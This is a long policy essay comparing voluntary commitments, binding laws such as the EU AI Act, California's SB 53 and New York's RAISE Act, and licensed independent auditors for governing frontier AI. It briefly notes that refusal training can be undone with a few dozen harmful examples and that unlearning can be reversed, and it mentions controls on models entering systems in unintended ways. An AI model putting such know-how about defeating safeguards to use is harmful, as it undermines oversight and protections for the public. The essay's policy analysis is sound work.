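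Whether that answer works depends on how much a company gains by releasing early while others wait. In an invented example, two developers each earn $300 million if both wait until their models are safe, and $200 million if both release early. If only one releases early, the one that waited earns $100 million.

If a company that releases early on its own earns only $250 million, perhaps because some customers distrust it, then a company that expects its rival to wait does better by also waiting and earning $300 million. A believable promise from each side is then enough for both to wait. But if releasing early alone earns $400 million, each company does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, and the promises fail. A penalty of more than $100 million for early release would make waiting the better choice again. The case for voluntary commitments therefore depends on either the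 gain from releasing early alone being small or something other than a regulator supplying the penalty.

### Whether the market supplies the penalty

Supporters of the September agreement say that the market discourages companies from releasing unsafe AI. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) argues that a company that does so risks lawsuits, lost customers, collapsing trust and an investor backlash, while heavy regulation would stifle start-ups and raise prices. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly thinks AI companies should answer for damage their agents cause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

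These penalties work best when the injured person is a customer who can leave. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients may never have heard of the developer and can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. They could sue, but it is unclear how such a case would go. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harms from chatbots. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. He thinks only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm.

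Unpredictable liability may make a company careful, perhaps more so than a modest fixed fine would. But people who rely on lawsuits to justify leaving the lead with developers already accept that courts will judge a company's conduct. They disagree with their critics only about whether anyone outside the company should also judge it before harm occurs.

### Tests that are too young to write into law

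Nobody yet knows how to test or restrain these models well. The Frontier Model Forum itself calls the safeguards "nascent". Developers can try to make a model unlearn a dangerous subject, but a small amount of further training may bring the knowledge back. Training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's training to refuse. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would also remove material that vaccine researchers and security staff need, and the model might still infer the missing information from harmless material.

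If a legislature had made unlearning compulsory when it first looked promising, every developer would now have to use a measure that an attacker can reverse, and would have less reason to look for a better one. A rule tied to a benchmark could become just as outdated, as OpenAI's trouble with ExploitBench suggests. Duball writes that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, similarly told reporters that proposals from an earlier House task force had been "rendered obsolete", which he blamed on both technical progress and a lack of consensus.

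These are strong arguments against a statute that prescribes particular tests, but much weaker ones against a statute that requires a result, or reasonable care, and leaves the method open. BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, favourably describes the duty of care in American injury law, under which courts ask whether someone took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. What counts as reasonable changes with the technology and with the person's role, expertise and resources. BSA thinks the standard is especially useful alongside a specific list of actions that companies can take to meet it. That list would need to be kept up to date, which a company, a standards body or a regulator could do.

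If the science is too immature for a regulator to write reliable tests into rules, the developer's decision to release a model rests on the same unreliable tests. Defenders of leaving the lead with developers reply that a company can correct a mistake in days, while a legislature may take years and its mistake binds everyone. A company can quickly fix a classifier that blocks too much, but correcting a classifier after it fails to stop an attack does not undo the harm.

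### What partners know about their own systems

A bank's engineers know which programs they can switch off for an hour to install a patch, and which old program everything else depends on. A regulator could ask for this information, but it would be incomplete and soon out of date. If repairs depend on such local knowledge, the quickest way to reduce the danger is to give the model to the people who have it. That was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. The Frontier Model Forum also lists sharing tools and information with outside defenders among the main kinds of safeguard. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading companies wanted to work with the government partly to get defensive tools to defenders sooner.

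The premise about local knowledge is hard to dispute, but it only implies that a power company should repair its own control systems, not that an AI developer should decide whether the company gets the model before a hospital with weaker defences. Partners know little about each other's weaknesses, and the developer relies largely on what they tell it. A government sees intelligence about attackers and has duties to people outside the programme, so it might rank the candidates better.

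Market-minded critics distrust that remedy. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 gave the government a role in choosing the trusted partners who receive powerful models first. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* reports that Londoño warned about where such a role could lead. The fear is presumably that officials would favour allies and punish critics. That is reasonable, though developers also have favourites, including their largest customers. Published admission criteria would limit favouritism by both officials and developers.

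### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

American policy in 2026 follows much of this reasoning. The June order invites developers to submit frontier models for a government security review before release. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the administration as relying on voluntary co-operation. But in May, when the White House was preparing its plans, Axios reported that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". An early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. If companies volunteer partly because they fear a binding rule, the voluntary system may work less well once that threat recedes.

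On 29 September, after months of incidents including the break-in at Hugging Face, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its premise, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, is that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories set dates for the agreement's four parts at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports those dates from a White House statement.

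| Part | What each company is to do | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) and keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
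| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), more accurately calls them official deadlines under a "nonbinding accord".

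The agreement also left most decisions to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards, which Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described as "generally grading each other's homework". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Supporters of flexibility would say the agreement is meant to give developers that freedom. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions open.

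A former official offers a stricter test in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The writer worked on agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investment for national security risks. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The writer objects that in the pact the six companies "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, where a government lawyer would insist on "will" or "shall". The pact ends more firmly, with the companies saying they are committed to the measures whether or not the law requires them. The December dates also improve on the original by making some of it checkable, such as whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. But a company could meet every deadline while giving its auditor little access and ignoring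 its findings.

### Two international statements

France led a declaration in November 2026 that Global News reported had early endorsements from the governments of Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and from the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. They agreed in general terms on a common framework for managing risk, on responsibility and accountability for everyone involved, and on sharing more information, including early warnings of serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. They also said they would work towards a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, without sensitive details. This could help outsiders, who now have trouble comparing one developer's warnings with another's.

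The declaration is non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but, based on the record of earlier pledges, expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up. The signatories themselves wanted governments to develop legal frameworks that would give companies certainty and protect citizens if large-scale damage occurred.

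The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. They came out of a meeting King Charles III held with technology companies in September. The ten principles include making AI safe, honest and transparent by design and sharing its benefits and burdens fairly. In its launch text, as carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the foundation says it does not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system" and lists no signatories.

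Press accounts differ on whether companies signed the principles, so it is safer to say that the companies supported them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, while LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says only that leading firms agreed to the principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a republished article, gives the most specific account. It reports that the companies helped draft the principles but none formally signed them, and that royal sources told the PA news agency that taking part showed voluntary support.

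The principles fit awkwardly with company leadership. One states that "technical power confers no right to govern", and another calls for international agreement on limits for bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. The Joint Commitment also says it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law over time. Even companies that want to lead now have therefore signed or supported texts that provide for a larger role for public authority later. They did much the same in 2023, when they gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies intended these to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. More than three years later, Congress was still at an impasse.

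### Evidence that would count against the view

The absence of a disaster would prove little either way, as with GPT-2. Comparing developers with outsiders would be more informative. If independent testers with the same access repeatedly found serious dangers that a developer had missed, the developer's advantage in knowledge would look smaller than its defenders suppose. It would be worse if executives repeatedly overruled staff who had found a danger, because the company would have had the knowledge and not used it.

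The argument that developers can act quickly is supported when a company tightens its safeguards within days of finding a flaw, and weakened when a company relaxes them soon after a rival's release with no new evidence that the risk has fallen. If a jurisdiction imposed a general duty and revised its guidance as tests improved, without delaying useful repairs, it would also be hard to maintain that binding rules lock in immature tests.

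The Joint Commitment will provide some evidence about self-regulation early in 2027. If a company misses a deadline, the delay itself will matter less than how the company explains it and whether customers or investors react, since they are supposed to do the enforcing. An auditor's report that a model's controls did not work would be a stronger test. It would be good evidence for self-regulation if the company then delayed the release or repaired the controls, but if it released the model anyway and lost nothing, the market would have failed to penalize it.

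At the September meeting in Scotland, Huang argued that safe deployment is each company's responsibility and not a matter for a co-ordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker. Days later he added his own condition, telling the journalist Ezra Klein that "we have to shut the labs down" if they can't make their models safe, though he did not say who would judge that.

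## The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules want a public authority to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and to have the legal power to act on that judgment. The developer could still find the dangers and build the safeguards, but it would not decide alone how much danger the public has to accept.

*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April 2026 article in Just Security, uses the case of Claude Mythos Preview to argue for binding rules. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold the model, which no regulator had the authority to require. The article describes the public as "relieved—rather than protected". It accepts that Anthropic chose reasonably, but objects that so much depended on one company's choice.

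### Why one company's restraint is not enough

A developer that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the loss if something goes wrong. As in the earlier payment-systems example, it may therefore gain from releasing the model even when waiting would be better overall. Lawsuits come only after the attack, whereas a binding rule can make the developer wait.

In 2023, three American civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, argued for binding rules in a proposal called *Zero Trust AI Governance*. According to *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the groups wanted the federal government to change developers' incentives. Companies would have to show that they met legal requirements both before and after release, so that the burden no longer fell on the people they harmed. The name comes from computer security, where "zero trust" means checking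 every user rather than trusting anyone by default.

Even a company that considered everyone's losses could control only its own models. Just Security asks what would happen if the next model like Mythos came from a laboratory whose leaders preferred a broad, rapid release, or from one that let anyone download it, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with a model in January 2025. Anthropic's caution would then have provided only some extra time. A law that applies to every developer in a market can at least stop a careless company from profiting by releasing first.

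The argument from legitimacy would hold even if every developer were careful. A power company's customers did not choose Anthropic's board and cannot remove it, yet its decision affects whether they have electricity. Democratic societies, in the article's words, "should not have to depend on the moral restraint of corporate leaders". By contrast, a court can overrule a regulator, and voters can replace the government that appointed it.

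The argument from legitimacy does not show that officials would estimate the risk more accurately than a developer would. Officials' authority is also limited to their own country. A regulator in Washington answers to American voters, but an attack may hit a hospital in Kenya. The argument is strongest on how much risk is acceptable and has little bearing on who should run the tests.

### The European Union's AI Act

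The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could do serious damage across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission, which enforces these rules, they apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

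Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists the developer's main duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model adequately secure. The article doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, which Just Security considers the law's most critical limitation.

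A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the missing procedure. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following it, or they can show the Commission that they have met the duties in another adequate way. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory writes a safety framework with criteria for accepting risk and the safeguards it would need at each level of danger. It must also forecast when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. It confirms the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it completes a full risk assessment before release.

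Before release, the signatory must then explain its judgment of the model in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. But under the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the signatory itself sets the acceptance criteria, determines whether the model meets them and decides whether to proceed.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to challenge the result. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the duties had already applied for a year before it gained these powers. The AI Office can now demand information and test a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it can also ask for source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

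The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request mitigation if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Commission may also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

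Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release. The AI Office says technical discussions remain its first choice, but that it may use its powers where discussions are not enough.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

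A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from its internal use of its models. The law bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

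The company largely decides what its framework contains. SB 53 requires it to describe its capability thresholds and safeguards, but does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. In effect, the law makes the company's voluntary commitments binding.

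New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers less time to report a serious incident and allows a higher fine for repeat violations. A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contact details before operating a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the regulator accepts the statement without assessing the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

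| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Companies placing the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same group, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
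| Before or at release | Assess and mitigate risks; under the code, report to the AI Office | Publish a framework and a report on the model | As in California, plus a statement of ownership |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
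| Power to stop a release | No prior approval, but the Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None on safety grounds |

The EU's fines could deter much more than California's. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but the maximum fine for one violation is a thousandth of that $1 billion. In the earlier example of two rival developers, waiting was worthwhile only if the penalty for releasing early was above $100 million, far more than California's fine. The EU's fine could exceed $100 million for any company with turnover above about $3.3 billion, though only if the early release also broke the law.

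### If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone

Suppose that in April 2026 Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to the public in Europe and the United States, and that the model was large enough to fall under all three laws. Under the EU's duties, which already applied, Anthropic would have had to assess and mitigate the risk before release and, if it was following the code, send its report to the AI Office. It would have struggled to show that it had mitigated the risk, since by its own account no reliable safeguards existed yet.

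However, the Commission could not have fined Anthropic or required it to withdraw the model until 2 August, almost four months after the actual launch of Project Glasswing. Attackers could have used the model throughout that time.

Under California's SB 53, Anthropic would have had to publish its report on the model by the day of release. If its framework ruled out the release, the attorney general could have sought a fine, but the law gave nobody the power to block the release. Anthropic could also have rewritten the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A general release would have added little to Anthropic's legal duties, because giving the model to Glasswing partners for use probably already counted as deployment.

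The report might also have omitted the main danger. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The definition may therefore exclude an attack that a criminal directs himself after using Mythos Preview to find a flaw, although this danger was one of the reasons Anthropic held the model back.

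New York's law was not yet in force, so it would have required nothing. Just Security was right that none of the three laws could have stopped the release in time. Its claim that no government could have stopped Anthropic was probably too strong, since the US government used other powers in June to suspend two later models. If a developer tried the same thing in Europe in December 2026, the Commission could also demand the model's withdrawal.

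### A power to pause

An article in Just Security proposes to close the gap by letting a regulator pause a release. The law would set a level of harm in advance, and the article describes SB 53's figures as reasonable. The regulator could test a model before the developer made it broadly available, and block its release if it found the risk unacceptable. The regulator could be the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, or a new agency.

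The article compares this to the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks. Developers could keep training and improving their models without permission, so the power would interfere with research less than a ban on building models would. It would apply to careless companies as well as careful ones, which matters more than its effect on Anthropic, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview anyway.

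SB 53's figure of $1 billion sets only the loss, *L*, in the rule *p* × *L* > *C*. A regulator would still have to estimate the probability, *p*, and decide how high a probability to allow. SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" leaves open whether a 0.5% chance is material. A pause power would give that decision to someone who answers to the public, but it would not make the probability easier to estimate. It also would not prevent accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

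The article also suggests that governments act earlier, by regulating access to computing power. Frontier training needs vast numbers of specialised chips, which a few firms make and a few cloud companies supply. Governments could require a licence for training runs above a certain size, or require a serious risk assessment before developers use that much computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order took a smaller step by making companies report their largest training runs, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

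Licensing could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials would have to decide before there was a model to test. They could examine the developer's security, its record and its plans for testing. Officials would have much better evidence when deciding whether to order a pause, so licensing makes most sense where the danger arises during training or where someone might steal the finished model.

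### SB 1047 and the weakening of the RAISE Act

California came close to stronger rules in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. According to Just Security, the bill would have required safety evaluations and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. It would also have let the attorney general sue for damages if a model caused a catastrophe or materially helped someone else cause one. Critics said the bill was wrong to measure danger by computing power, and that the shutdown duty would discourage developers from publishing models openly, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, a decision the article attributes to concerns about the kill switch.

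SB 53 followed a year later without the kill switch or the suits for damages. It kept a threshold based on computing power, which suggests that the choice of measure was not the main obstacle to the earlier bill. Critics could fairly reply that a crude measure does less harm when the companies it covers by mistake only have to publish documents.

Much the same happened in New York. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, explains that the March 2026 amendments removed the ban. They also removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and special protection for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3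 million.

Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was fair, because a company might not know beforehand whether a release was legal. But courts already apply standards of reasonableness in injury cases, and the state could have added guidance on what counted as unreasonable instead of removing the ban.

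### Whether rules would age, miss the danger or drive developers away

The EU's compute threshold shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon capture hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or add capability tests. They also wanted it to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

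Two American state laws also allow for some change. A California agency must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, although only the legislature can change them. New York's regulator can add reporting duties itself. But the more freely officials can revise a rule, the harder it is for companies to plan around it.

The complaint that computing power is a poor proxy for danger has merit. A small specialised model may be more dangerous than a large general one, and according to SB 53's own findings, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by mostly Chinese contributors, avoids this problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold.

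Developers know before training starts roughly how much computing power they will use, and outsiders have some chance of checking. A model's abilities become clear only through later tests, most of which the developer runs. Rules should therefore use a compute threshold to decide who must test a model, and the test results to decide whether the developer may release it.

Existing laws largely spare small developers. California and New York place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU code allows simpler compliance for smaller firms. The two state laws require smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but they fine only large developers for failing to do so. This leaves a risk, because a model from a small company can do as much damage as one from a large company. But extending costly rules to small developers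 might also benefit the largest companies, which can afford lawyers that a new competitor cannot.

Moving abroad would help a company less than the objection implies if it wanted to keep European customers, because EU law applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the company is based. But a company could give up that market, and a foreign rival could publish a model for anyone to download. Just Security proposes controls on chip exports to slow such rivals, while accepting that the technology will eventually spread. The controls would give governments time to write rules but would not make those rules enforceable everywhere.

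A company that wanted to escape regulation would also have little trouble finding somewhere to go. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for limiting risk and controlling deployment. But the report also recommends testing for dangerous abilities and setting capability thresholds before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but their support makes it harder to assume that every rival would reject such rules.

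### Federal law

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by late November 2026. Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, pre-release evaluations and ways of suspending or shutting down dangerous systems. According to Just Security, earlier bills failed because of partisanship, worry about losing a race with China and disputes over whether federal law should override state law.

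A Trump administration executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House has since urged Congress to override state laws, though Cooley notes that California's and New York's remain valid until Congress or the courts act. A federal statute could introduce the pause power that supporters of binding rules want. But if it overrode the state laws and required less than they do, American developers would have fewer binding duties than now.

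## The case for independent assessors under public authority

Some people want a public authority to set the results developers must achieve, or at least to decide who is fit to judge them, while private organisations do the testing and auditing. The authority would license or recognise these independent assessors and could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

The arrangement combines elements of the other two positions. A private assessor can usually pay engineers better than a ministry can, and it can change its tests without waiting for a legislature, which matters while the tests are still new. A public authority answers to voters and can keep a developer from picking a friendly examiner. The Joint Commitment lacks this safeguard because it has each company hire its own auditor. The case for the arrangement depends on whether private assessors will report findings that are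 unfavorable to developers.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators that could deliver them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could compare them on cost and efficiency and switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expected the competition to produce better oversight methods, some using AI.

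In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy analyst Dean Ball draws on Hadfield and Clark's work to propose a system that would be voluntary for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. The commission would examine the bodies' competence and independence but would have no broad power to write rules. Ball therefore gives government less control over the outcome than Hadfield and Clark do, though he thinks lawmakers could set targets, such as for the number of harmful incidents, once they had data.

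Either version could tempt developers to pick the most lenient examiner. Ball's remedy is a kind of collective punishment. Suppose two developers choose the same lax examiner, and one releases a model that causes major harm because the examiner neglected its checks. The commission could revoke the examiner's licence, and both developers would lose the legal protection that came with certification. Each would then have a reason to avoid an examiner that overlooked the other's faults.

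Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It might also be hard to use, because a commission would hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits overnight, and developers would know that.

The proposal is more persuasive when it calls for the private bodies to examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, instead of one model at a time. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for a single version would soon be out of date.

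### What certification is worth in court

A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, and Ball proposes a safe harbour under which nobody could sue a certified developer for injury or damage caused by someone else's misuse of its model. He compares AI with the telephone and electricity, whose suppliers are not liable when people use them to commit fraud. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards through a series of unusual cases.

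The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could therefore still face claims over an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. But if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could usually sue only the criminal, who might be abroad or have no money. Many people who would let developers take the lead in managing risk count on lawsuits to discourage careless releases. A full safe harbour would replace much of that deterrent with a yearly audit.

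Ball accepts that lawmakers might choose weaker protection for developers. They could limit the safe harbour to smaller harms, for example those below $500 million in property damage. For larger harms, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. Lawmakers could also replace the whole safe harbour with such a presumption, though fewer companies might then join the scheme.

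In *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) suggest protection from liability for limited periods. Under their model, government sets a goal, public and private organisations agree on how to measure it, and a market of auditors checks the results. They admit that no such market existed when they wrote, and warn that it could turn into "audit and process theater".

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Must developers take part? | Legal protection |
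|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government sets outcomes and private regulators choose methods | Yes | Not needed to attract developers |
| Ball | Licensed private bodies | No | Safe harbour for misuse by others, or a presumption of reasonable care |
| Carvão and colleagues | Government sets the goal; public and private organisations agree on the measures | Usually not | Protection for a limited period |
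| California's SB 813, as signed | Assessors propose methods and the state decides whether to recognise the assessors | No | A court may take an audit into account |

### California's optional assessors

California's SB 813 started out closer to Ball's plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version contained a legal presumption that might have shielded developers of certified models in civil cases. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which a state commission would write a minimum safety standard and a more advanced one.

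Governor Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its text. The law gives a state department, the Government Operations Agency, until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can gain or lose the status of "independent verification organization". The grounds for losing it must cover conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The law has no commission, state safety standards or presumption.

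A developer doesn't have to use one of these organisations. If it does, it chooses which one and pays a market rate, though the payment may not depend on the result. The law gives the assessor no right to see specific information and no power to delay a release. The assessor must report each year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but it need not report what it found at any company.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment. That description is fair, but the law gives developers little incentive to use the framework. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Compared with Ball's safe harbour, this leaves victims much better off but gives developers less reason to volunteer for assessment.

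Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. Under the final text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may check whether an AI company's internal controls meet the requirements of state law from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past year.

The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. The auditor must list what it could not examine, including gaps in the access it received. This is useful because the report would record the gap if a company withheld its most important records. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

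The legislature loosened one safeguard. A draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

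Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that Illinois, California and New York have together created a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate nationwide.

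The developer retains the auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the firm and can hire a different one the next year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. That rules out an auditor that owns shares in its client, but it must allow an ordinary fee, or nobody could do the work. The developer must publish at least a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, and must give the full report to a state agency and the attorney general if they ask.

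The law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the law, while Crowell & Moring says it covers the model's risks and the measures against them. The difference would matter because an auditor checking compliance might confirm that a developer had followed its own safety framework without assessing whether the framework was adequate. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a wider move from self-reporting to independent verification, which is consistent with either description.

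A developer could also launch several models between annual audits, and the auditor cannot block any of them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, without waiting for a law, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These evaluators could follow decisions as staff made them, whereas a yearly auditor sees mostly records.

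Anthropic compared its plan with bank supervision, in which officials work inside large banks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects that the plan leaves out what makes such officials effective. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator working in an AI developer's offices has none of these powers, even if it may publish its findings.

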